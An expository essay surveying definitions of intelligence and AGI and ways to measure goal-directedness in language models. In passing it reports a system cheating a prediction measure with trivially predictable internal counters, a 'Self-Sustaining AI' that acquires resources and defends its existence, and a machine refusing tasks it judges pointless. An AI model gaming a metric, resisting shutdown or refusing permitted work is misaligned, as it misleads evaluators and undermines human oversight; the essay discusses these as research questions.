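Chollet's formula counts the knowledge and experience a system needed to become skilled, but not the time or memory it needs to think. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, included limits on these resources in his definition. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defined intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", as he had in 1995.

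### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

A longer version of the definition refers to an information-processing system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system meets Wang's condition of insufficient knowledge and resources if its processing power is limited, new tasks can arrive at any moment with deadlines, and those tasks may be unlike anything it has met. Adaptation includes changing the environment to suit the system as well as changing the system to suit the environment. The term refers to the effort rather than the result, so a system can make the best use of its experience and still fail.

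Wang offered this as a working definition, which gives researchers a goal, whereas a dictionary definition reports how people use a word. He judged working definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. By the first criterion, a definition should exclude a program that alphabetizes names, because most people don't consider it intelligent. Wang's definition excludes this program because the program already has a complete method and enough memory and time to carry it out.

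Deep Blue had to choose its moves within a time limit, but it also fails because it did not learn from experience and could only play chess. The gigantic look-up table has a stored reply for every conversation it can encounter, so it has nothing to adapt to. A system that only answers questions qualifies if it learns from experience and can handle questions unlike those it has seen. The able person who hands in a blank sheet also qualifies, because the definition refers to a capacity, which she still has.

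### Whether limits belong in the definition

Legg and Hutter considered it either superfluous or wrong for a definition of intelligence to require limited resources. If every machine has limited resources, the requirement is unnecessary. If someone built a machine without such limits, it would be odd to deny that so powerful a machine was intelligent. They added that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, people would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

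The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size or computing power, but Wang doesn't do this. He treats the shortage as a condition under which the system works, and both the rat and the human meet that condition. The example also doesn't count against Chollet's kind of efficiency, which concerns prior knowledge and experience.

Wang means resources that are insufficient for the system's tasks, so the objection that limits are superfluous also misses his point. Every real computer is finite, but one that sorts a thousand names has more than enough memory and time. Russell's bounded optimality also takes a machine's limits into account, but it assumes a known set of environments, whereas Wang's system has to cope with unforeseen tasks.

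The main disagreement is over machines with unlimited resources. Wang holds that such a machine would not need intelligence. For example, a device that can try all 10,000 codes for a safe with a four-digit lock in a second doesn't need to be clever, but a burglar with time for only twenty tries has to think about which keys look worn and when the owner was born.

But if the safe locks permanently after three wrong codes, the fast device needs clues as much as the burglar does. Similarly, AIXI has unlimited computing power but does not know which environment it is in. Wang's argument therefore shows that intelligence needs some shortage, but a shortage of knowledge is enough. Legg and Hutter's argument shows that people can rank systems by performance without mentioning resources, but their ranking does not distinguish a system that tries everything from one that chooses well whenever both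 succeed.

### Effort without success

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of the experts in a 2018 survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis agreed with Wang's definition, the highest figure for any of nine definitions. But Chen finds adaptation too broad, since bacteria adapt, some viruses can infect several species, and microscopic animals called tardigrades survive freezing. Wang can exclude the tardigrade if its body survives the cold without processing any information about it, but bacteria that adjust their behaviour to chemical signals are harder to exclude.

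A more serious problem is that effort alone doesn't separate good thinking from bad. Suppose two visitors are lost in a strange town, and both adapt as best they can, revising their routes as they go. One soon finds the station, while the other draws the wrong conclusion from every street sign. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that Wang's definition should give slightly more weight to success at tasks, which would bring it closer to how people describe animals and human experts.

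Their amendment is sensible, but it requires someone to say what counts as success. Chen notes that for living things, adaptation can mean a better chance of survival. Chen's proposed test for a machine, which takes its goal from whoever set the task, is whether the machine can do that task in a wider range of conditions, such as recognising faces in Kenya after training in Japan.

### Gamez's measure of prediction

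Prediction offers a standard of success that doesn't depend on a system's goals, because a forecast is right or wrong whoever makes it. Gamez (2025), in *P*, proposed a universal measure of intelligence based on the hypothesis that prediction is its most important component. An earlier version appeared in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, where Gamez objected to measures based on goals and rewards. He argued that people find drinking beer and watching Netflix rewarding, but success at either is poor evidence of intelligence. He added that, to a computer, a variable named "reward" is no different from one named "punishment".

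In the earlier version, an agent assigns probabilities to what its own sensors or other internal states will register next. This is fairer than comparing its predictions with the world as people see it, since a dog should not lose marks for failing to predict colours it cannot see. The tester then compares the predicted probabilities, *p*, with the actual ones, *q*, by a formula called the Hellinger distance:

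H = √(½ Σ (√p<sub>i</sub> − √q<sub>i</sub>)²)

H is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch, so each prediction earns 1 − H. The agent's predictive intelligence in one environment is

PI = (K / L) Σ (1 − H)

The sum covers all the agent's predictions in every situation it can tell apart. L is the length of those predictions as a string of data and K is their length after compression, so simple, repetitive predictions score lower.

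Gamez tried this on a simulated agent in a maze, which could sense whether a neighbouring square was empty, a wall or a reward. Before the agent had any experience of a move, it gave every possible result the same probability. If there are three possible results and the next square is always a wall, the untrained agent scores about 0.35 for its prediction, and it scores 1 once it has learned to expect the wall. Gamez acknowledged that guessing should score zero and suggested subtracting the score of a random guesser.

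The formula reduces an agent's total score across several environments if the environments are similar. Describing two nearly identical mazes together takes hardly more length than describing one, so the formula roughly halves the sum of their scores, and mastering the second maze adds almost nothing to the total. Gamez called this total crystallised intelligence and its rate of change fluid intelligence. An agent that has learned everything about its surroundings therefore has no fluid intelligence, even if it would learn a new maze as fast as before.

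Gamez also described how a system could cheat by creating thousands of internal counters that go up by one at every step, which it could predict perfectly in any environment. He proposed giving less weight to internal states that have little connection with the outside world. This might work, but the tester still has to decide which of a system's states count as predictions, and there are many possible choices for a brain or a computer.

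On this measure, a chess program can predict well only within chess. A look-up table of accurate predictions could have a high crystallised score, but its fluid score would be zero because its entries never change. A system that only answers questions loses nothing by not acting, which is why some safety researchers want to build systems that only predict. The person with the blank sheet also keeps her score, provided the tester can find out which answers she expects to be right.

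### Whether predicting well means achieving goals

According to Chen, Gamez holds that, for AI systems, the ability to predict is equivalent to the ability to achieve goals. This fits poorly with Gamez's earlier paper, which recommended prediction because it separates an agent's understanding from its goals. The two abilities are equivalent in some cases. For example, if a program's only goal is to label photographs correctly and its labels count as predictions, its accuracy is also its rate of success. Chen doubts that the equivalence still holds once a system has several goals or creates new ones.

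Better prediction doesn't guarantee better goal achievement, even when the goal is fixed. Suppose a farmer only wants to save her seedlings from frost. One forecaster is right about almost everything but misses every frost, while another is right only about frosts. The second is more useful to her despite being less accurate overall. Even an accurate frost warning doesn't help unless somebody covers the plants. Similarly, AIXI and its reward-avoiding twin predict equally well, but one seeks reward and the other avoids it. Prediction and goal achievement are equivalent only if the system's goal is to be accurate on the same questions that the tester scores.

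Achieving a goal doesn't always require prediction either, as a simple thermostat shows.

Chen uses Carnap's criteria to compare definitions of intelligence based on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, reward, adaptation, learning efficiency and prediction. Chen concludes that prediction is the best starting point but incomplete. If intelligence were only prediction, a weather-forecasting system would be intelligent, and two people who both expect rain would be equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella. Chen therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

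The umbrella example is a weak objection because the person without one may not mind getting wet, and a measure of ability should rate two people equally if they differ only in what they want. Chen gives a better example, in which two people both foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves oil presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out at harvest time. She thought of an action that had not occurred to the first person, though she predicted the harvest no better.

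Chen calls the capacity to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and assigning values to situations. A system that only answers questions could have the first ability, since it could suggest the presses to anyone who asked. Assigning values is closer to having a goal. Chen combines the two and requires an intelligent subject to be motivated to gain something, although the gain may go to its family or country. Under this definition, a system without such motivation would not be intelligent, however good its predictions and suggestions were.

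Chen concluded in January 2026 that the AI agents in wide business use were not intelligent, because they lacked gainability or "spontaneous" prediction, which means simulating future possibilities without an outside trigger. The claim about prediction already looks doubtful, since GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to predict guards' patrols in an ARC-AGI-3 game, which is hard to describe as a mere reaction. The claim about gainability depends on whose benefit counts. In Chen's proposed test, a laundry robot decides when to hang out the washing and bring it in, and the benefit is measured by how wet the clothes are. Dry clothes benefit the robot's owner, so the test would not show whether the robot itself valued anything.

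Under Chen's definition, a chess program can predict the results of its moves but gains nothing itself from winning, and a look-up table does neither. The person with the blank sheet earns no marks, but she may be acting on an accurate prediction that an hour outdoors will make her happier.

### Becoming an agent

Chen's subject already values certain things, just as Legg and Hutter's agent already has a task. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that such definitions assume an already formed agent, with a clear boundary, certain abilities and a goal, in an environment that exists independently of it. Real agents have to develop first. A newborn baby, for example, has no ambition to become a dancer or an engineer, and has yet to learn where its body ends and the world begins.

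Weinbaum and Veitas therefore define intelligence as a process of self-organisation by which intelligent agents come to exist as distinct individuals. They call this process open-ended intelligence. Through it, something comes to distinguish itself from its surroundings, to recognise objects there, and to care about some outcomes more than others. In their view, general intelligence starts with "the formation or identification of the problems to be solved". The process could take place in any self-organising network of interacting parts, not only in a single brain.

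Weinbaum and Veitas argue that giving an agent a universal goal that includes every other goal would not avoid their objection. Such a goal would be absurd, they say, because whatever serves some goals works against others, as heating a room defeats the goal of cooling it. This is true of a single agent pursuing every goal at once, but universal intelligence does not require that, since each environment has its own task.

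They also argue that the usual framework excludes environments with other intelligent agents, whose goals may take shape only as the agents interact. This is an overstatement, because a computable environment can contain another learning program. But the criticism has some force when AIXI faces another AIXI, because AIXI then loses its guarantee of accurate prediction.

On this view, Deep Blue and the look-up table show no intelligence of their own, because their makers fixed both what they are and what they do. A system that only answers questions works on problems that other people identified. Its training might qualify as a formative process, much as Chollet attributes intelligence more to the system that writes a program than to the program itself. The able person has already formed her own aims, and her decision that the problem sheet is not worth her time may continue that process.

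Nobody can say precisely when the process is occurring or how much of it there is. Weinbaum and Veitas admit that open-ended intelligence "can never be spoken of clearly". They answer that babies learn to talk even though their first attempts are never clear. This is a reason to keep working on the idea, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two systems is more intelligent.

An ability is also distinct from the way it was acquired. If someone could assemble an exact copy of a mathematician, the copy would prove theorems as well as she does, and most people would call it intelligent even though it had no childhood. Open-ended intelligence is therefore more convincing as an account of where agents and goals come from than as a replacement for every definition of what agents can do.

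### Whose goal each definition requires

Gamez's measure requires a tester who scores the system's predictions, but the system itself needs no goal. Wang's definition requires something for the system to adapt towards, which could be a user's task or a desire of its own. Chen's definition requires the system itself to value some outcomes over others, even if the benefit goes to someone else. Weinbaum and Veitas require no goal at the start, but the process must produce one, which then belongs to the new agent.

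## Definitions of AGI with and without autonomy

Most definitions of intelligence describe something that comes in degrees. Definitions of AGI usually set a threshold instead, and a system qualifies once it matches people across some range of tasks. Some also require the system to act without direction, and a few require it to have goals of its own.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes his description of systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The word "usable" suggests a tool. An army could use such a system to plan its logistics and still make every decision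 itself.

Shane Legg later arrived at the same term without knowing of Gubrud's paper. According to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), he and Cassio Pennachin were struggling in 2002 to find a title for a book about AI with broad abilities. Goertzel emailed colleagues for suggestions, and Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001. The book, published in 2007, described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve many kinds of complex problems and learn to solve new ones.

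Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", a definition Legg and Hutter included in their collection. He also used goals to explain the new term AGI. Narrow AI performs a specific task in a specific setting, while a general system can adapt when its goals or circumstances change and can apply what it learned in pursuing one goal to another. The idea of intelligence as goal achievement therefore entered the field along with the name AGI. The book's description also required autonomous self-control, but a system can achieve goals without it. GPS, for example, worked on whatever problem its users gave it.

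### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not specify whether autonomy means working without supervision or choosing one's own goals. Working without supervision is enough for most paid work, since employees also work towards goals that other people set. The Charter therefore does not seem to require a system to have goals of its own.

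A definition of AGI that requires autonomy excludes a system that only answers questions. Such a system might give better advice than any lawyer or engineer, but people would still have to decide what to ask it and then carry out its advice.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the Charter's standard treats unpaid work as less important. Other economic tests have different gaps. Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that AI programs can do acceptably, which requires breadth. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Their test requires initiative, but a program that only traded shares might pass it.

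### "Levels of AGI"

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, published "Levels of AGI". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, the group analysed nine earlier definitions and case studies and decided to judge systems by what they can do rather than how they do it. They rated systems on two scales, performance and generality. As quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they defined performance as the "depth" of a system's capabilities compared with people's, and generality as the "breadth" of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

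In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary of the upper levels, a "Competent" general system performs as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. An "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The Go program AlphaGo was a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. The leading general systems of about 2024 were still "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent.

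The phrase "most tasks" allows very uneven systems to qualify. Suppose there were only ten kinds of task, and a system outperformed 95 per cent of skilled adults at six and hardly anyone at the other four. It would be an Expert by the wording above, though nobody could rely on it for the remaining tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework has only two grades of generality, narrow and general, and propose five based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

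Morris and colleagues dealt with autonomy separately, as a question of how people and AI systems interact at each level. An Expert system would be equally Expert whether people used it only to answer questions or let it work unsupervised. However, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that Morris and colleagues rejected the money-making test partly because it might introduce alignment risks, the risks that a system will pursue something people don't want.

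### Scoring human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by analysing which abilities tend to vary together across a century of tests. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities from the theory, adapted tests for each, and weighted the abilities equally. Anyone can grade an AI by hand, using the best tests available at the time.

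| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on storing memories, so neither could, for example, recall the plot of a film that a user had shown it the previous weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps, for instance by giving a model a long record of past conversations each time, which uses working memory to make up for the missing long-term memory. They consider this inefficient and expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

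A total score also hides gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 per cent and still be unable to store any new memories, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that penalise imbalance, which reduce GPT-5's score to about 24 per cent, though the size of the reduction depends on the average used. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would give GPT-5 zero because it scored zero in one category.

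In August 2026, the project's web page, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still gave 27 and 57 per cent as its example scores. The 57 per cent score is for a model from 2025, so it does not show whether a later model qualifies.

Goals play a small part in this scoring. Planning is worth one point out of a hundred, and in the sample question the examiner supplies the goal, which is to plan a 14-day trip to three cities that fits certain flights and a meeting with a friend. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They note that such a system could arrive before or after AGI. Their definitions therefore allow for an AGI that might act only when asked and a Self-Sustaining AI that might know very little.

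### What changed for Legg after 2007

Legg is also the last-named author of a 2026 paper by Burnell and colleagues that proposes a way to measure progress towards AGI. They divide human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition. They want to test AI systems on unpublished tasks for each faculty and compare the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that scored above the median in all ten faculties would do at least as well as half the sample in each.

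Universal intelligence gave people no special place, but Legg's later work uses them as the standard. It also replaces the single number with a profile of ten scores, which requires choosing tasks but not a reference machine. Legg is still interested in what a system can do rather than how it does it.

The role of goals has changed more. Under the 2007 formula, an agent gets no credit for abilities it does not use to gain reward. Burnell and colleagues list the ability to set and maintain goals under "executive functions", alongside planning and the control of habits. They also separate capabilities from propensities, which are what a system "will tend to do", such as its willingness to take risks. They leave measuring propensities to other work, but say that researchers need to do it to judge how safe a system will be.

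Legg need not have changed his mind about what intelligence is. He could accept both the 2007 definition, which was meant to cover any possible machine, and the later papers, which describe a milestone that people could recognise. But separating capabilities from propensities allows for a system that has an ability and does not use it, a case the 2007 formula excluded. The separation doesn't solve the practical problem, because a system that made no effort would also do badly on tests of the ten faculties.

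Burnell and colleagues decided to test whole systems, including any built-in tools. They admit that this is like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. McCarthy's definition raises the same difficulty. Burnell and colleagues partly address it by giving the people in the comparison the same tools as the machine.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the field should abandon AGI as its aim. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that people have general intelligence, is a coauthor. The paper argues that evolution made people specialists in the skills they needed to survive, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary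 computers can easily beat him.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had replied to this argument in December 2025. They said it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a fair answer to the claim about unlimited resources. But the chess example concerns how well people perform, while generality concerns how many different things they can do, so someone who plays chess badly but can also cook and repair bicycles is more general than Deep Blue.

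Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they list one failure for each definition they reject:

| Definition | Failure | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis: nearly any cognitive task people can do | Not consistent | It covers only human tasks and omits physical ones |
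| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | Not consistent | Chollet himself calls human cognition general only in a limited sense |
| "Levels of AGI" | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot produce high performance on so many tasks |
| Legg and Hutter | Not feasible | The same problem arises for all computable environments |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

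Their original list includes the Charter's wording twice. In one entry, they wrongly credit it to Morris and colleagues and reject it as inconsistent because economically valuable work is only a subset of tasks.

The charges of inconsistency hold only if "general" means unlimited, and few people who use the term mean that. Legg and Hutter's formula is a scale rather than a target, so the charge against it is mistaken. No machine can reach the top of the scale, but the formula still gives a score to every agent below it.

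The proposed replacement, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is the capacity to learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to learn useful tasks they cannot. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, except that they reject the word "general" and do not want human performance as the benchmark. They leave "useful" undefined. Their proposal is also open to the objection they made to the Charter, because testers can measure the speed of learning only on particular tasks, which someone has to choose.

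### Autonomy, goals and answering questions

Superhuman adaptable intelligence requires neither autonomy nor goals, but some recent definitions of AGI require one or both. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) uses the term only for systems that adapt at least as generally as a human scientist, and says this requires autonomy, agency and motives. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a scale on which the level labelled AGI requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) describes an intermediate stage of systems that don't need engineers to choose their settings, and distinguishes them from general systems, which form their own goals.

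The last column of the table gives each definition's likely verdict on a system that answers questions extremely well and does nothing else.

| Definition | Requires autonomy? | Requires goals? | Could a question-answering system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | No | No | Yes, if its answers could replace human intelligence in nearly any operation |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book (2007) | Yes, to a reasonable degree | Not stated | Probably not, for lack of self-control |
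| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Yes, to a high degree | Not its own | No |
| "Levels of AGI" (2023) | No | No | Yes, if it does well enough on most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Only the examiner's | Yes, if it can also see, hear, draw and remember |
| Burnell and colleagues | No | Only the ability to set them | Perhaps, but the tests also cover controlling a computer |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | No | No | No, because people can also do physical tasks |
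| *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* | Yes | Yes, as motives | No |
| *The Geometry of Benchmarks* | Yes, in improving itself | Not stated | Only if it also improves itself |
| Kriuk | Yes, in choosing goals | Yes, its own | No |

Whether a system counts as AGI under these definitions depends on more than its autonomy. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude the question-answering system because it has no body, although they don't require it to act on its own. A robot arm controlled by an operator might satisfy them without making the system more autonomous. Letting the system send emails and spend money without approval would bring it closer to meeting the Charter's definition without making it better at answering questions.

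### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. The system's generality is then its average score over tasks drawn at those frequencies. Leike and Hutter similarly concluded that a system's measured universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine.

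Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the frequencies of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. Suppose the standard is to succeed at 95 per cent of tasks, and a system succeeds at exactly 95 per cent. If the tasks it fails become slightly more common, it no longer qualifies, although the system itself hasn't changed. The underlying score is more stable. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing one task in a hundred can change the average by at most 0.01. The instability comes mainly from drawing a sharp line, so the result is a better argument for reporting degrees than for abandoning measurement.

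No computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI. The same limit applies to a system that examines itself. Testers can still gather good evidence about a particular system.

In Majumdar's framework, an autonomous agent needs little help after receiving a goal, but it does not have to choose its own goals. The framework draws goals from a given distribution, turns each into a task, and counts any further exchanges needed to clarify the goal as part of the resources the agent uses.

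### Claims that AGI has arrived

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that large language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that filings in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made a similar claim about GPT-4 and its successors. It also reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft limits Microsoft's rights to anything that counts as AGI, and that leaked documents tied the threshold to 100 billion dollars in profit. Such a threshold gives both companies a financial interest in when AGI is declared. Profit is also weak evidence of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

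Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several kinds of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on human ability tests, on efficiency in learning, or on a ladder of capabilities did not. Economic definitions left the claim undecided without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so other assessors might classify some of them differently. But the test does show a gap in the argument, because outperforming an adult on many tasks is a weaker achievement than matching the full range of an adult's abilities.

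The same gap appeared in September 2026, when a TNW headline disputed "OpenAI's AGI number", meaning GPT-6 Astra's top score on ARC-AGI-3. Even if undisputed, the score would not settle whether Astra meets most definitions of AGI. It is relevant to Chollet's definition, but it does not show whether Astra can remember a user's film from last weekend, as Hendrycks and colleagues require, or do most paid work without supervision, as the Charter requires.

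### Values in the definitions

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI depends on judgements about what is worth doing or building. In their view, "intelligence", like "health", both describes something and evaluates it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded that language models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, so in their claim about "the most important parts" of AGI they assume that these weaknesses matter less than the models' strengths. "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks, which is another such judgement, since a test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen would be no harder to score than many tests of mental tasks.

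This does not make the definitions arbitrary. An economic standard makes sense for someone who wants to know when machines will replace office workers, and ability tests make sense for a psychologist who wants to compare minds. The criticism is strongest when people choose a definition for one purpose and use its results for another. For example, a high score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is little evidence about whether a system would act without permission, because the score measures cognitive abilities.

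Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also question an assumption that many of these definitions share with Legg and Hutter's, that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. They suggest that it could also include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. A machine intelligent in this sense might refuse a task it judged pointless. The able person who hands in a blank sheet might also be showing intelligence, if she is right that the problems are not worth solving.

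## Ability and goal pursuit measured separately in language models

Large language models are a useful test of whether broad ability requires pursuing goals, because they gain much of their ability from training that sets them no task in the world. In this first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and is scored only on the accuracy of its predictions. The resulting model can still translate, write programs and answer exam questions, including some that people had expected only an agent to manage.

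When a language model predicts text about goals, it is easy to confuse this with pursuing them. If a story describes a general planning a siege, a good continuation contains a plausible plan. That plan serves the general's goal, but if the story switched to the defenders, the model would just as readily write a plan for them.

Developers then train the model to follow instructions and complete tasks, since customers pay for finished work. They also connect it to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results, so it can work on one programming task for hours. Legg and Hutter's broad definition of an agent covers the model both before and after these changes, so describing the effect of the later training requires a measure of the degree to which a system pursues a goal.

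### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an observer may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The observer can choose between the stances by comparing how well they predict, a criterion the cyberneticists of 1943 had not supplied.

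*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Physics predicts a falling stone better than the intentional stance does, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. For a thermostat, "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it tries to keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance suits a game-playing computer much better. AlphaGo's move-proposing network is mechanically a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but an observer can predict a lot from the short statement that it wants to win.

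Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a simulated grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two hypotheses about its path. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle follows a rule that bases its next move on its last move and the square in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, it is heading for one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, which is then updated by Bayes' rule according to how well the hypothesis predicted the moves.

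When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as likely under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis, which raised the probability that it was an agent to 99.9 per cent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent. Triangles that ran in circles or followed the walls counted as devices, although an onlooker might have said that the one following the walls wanted to avoid them.

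The result depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. Because the calculation allowed only two, device or agent, it gave a triangle that moved at random a 92 per cent probability of being a device, even though no simple rule explained its path. A triangle heading for an unmarked corner might also be classed as a device, because that corner was not on the list of goals. The gigantic look-up table would probably count as an agent, because listing its entries takes vastly longer than stating its aim of keeping up a sensible conversation.

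### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also started from Dennett's idea, but measured how strongly behaviour indicates a particular goal. Their method predicts what a system would do if it pursued the goal with a certain level of success and otherwise acted as randomly as possible. They called this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, because entropy measures randomness. The tester finds the level of success that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, then calculates how much better those predictions are than guessing.

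In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction therefore gives a probability of 0.8 to a move towards the cheese. The method scores each prediction by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual move, so the average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing with a probability of 0.5 for each direction averages −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

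A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases, much as Alexander and Hutter's measure gives negative scores to agents that avoid reward. A mouse that cannot affect whether it gets the cheese scores 0. The measure therefore avoids a problem with some other definitions, which count an agent as pursuing every goal it cannot influence.

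The score measures evidence for a goal, so it also depends on how easy the goal is. In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid and measured an agent that always took the best route. Its score for reaching the target fell as the area grew, because more ways of moving would have reached the target anyway.

Choosing which outcome to measure is especially hard for language models. If the list of possible goals is long enough, it includes producing exactly the outputs that a given system produces, so any system that always responds the same way to the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model by the text it writes would reveal little. A tester would learn more from an effect of the text, such as whether a user buys the product the model recommended.

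The measure also doesn't separate goal pursuit from ability. A mouse that goes the wrong way one time in five scores 0.19 whether it has a poor sense of smell or doesn't always bother to follow the smell.

### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt and colleagues tried to make this separation for language models. They defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculated it as

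GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model used all its relevant ability, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the testers had underestimated its ability.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. Picking two at random gives an average height of 16 centimetres. If the model can measure well enough to average 17.8 but actually averages 17.2, its score is its actual gain over random picking divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. Another model that also averages 17.2 but could not have measured any better scores 1, because it is doing its best.

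Everitt and colleagues used four tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities they tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks of unknown height and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, and state the answer | Thinking of arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
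| Plan and execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The same three, and building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this when the heights are unknown | All of the above |

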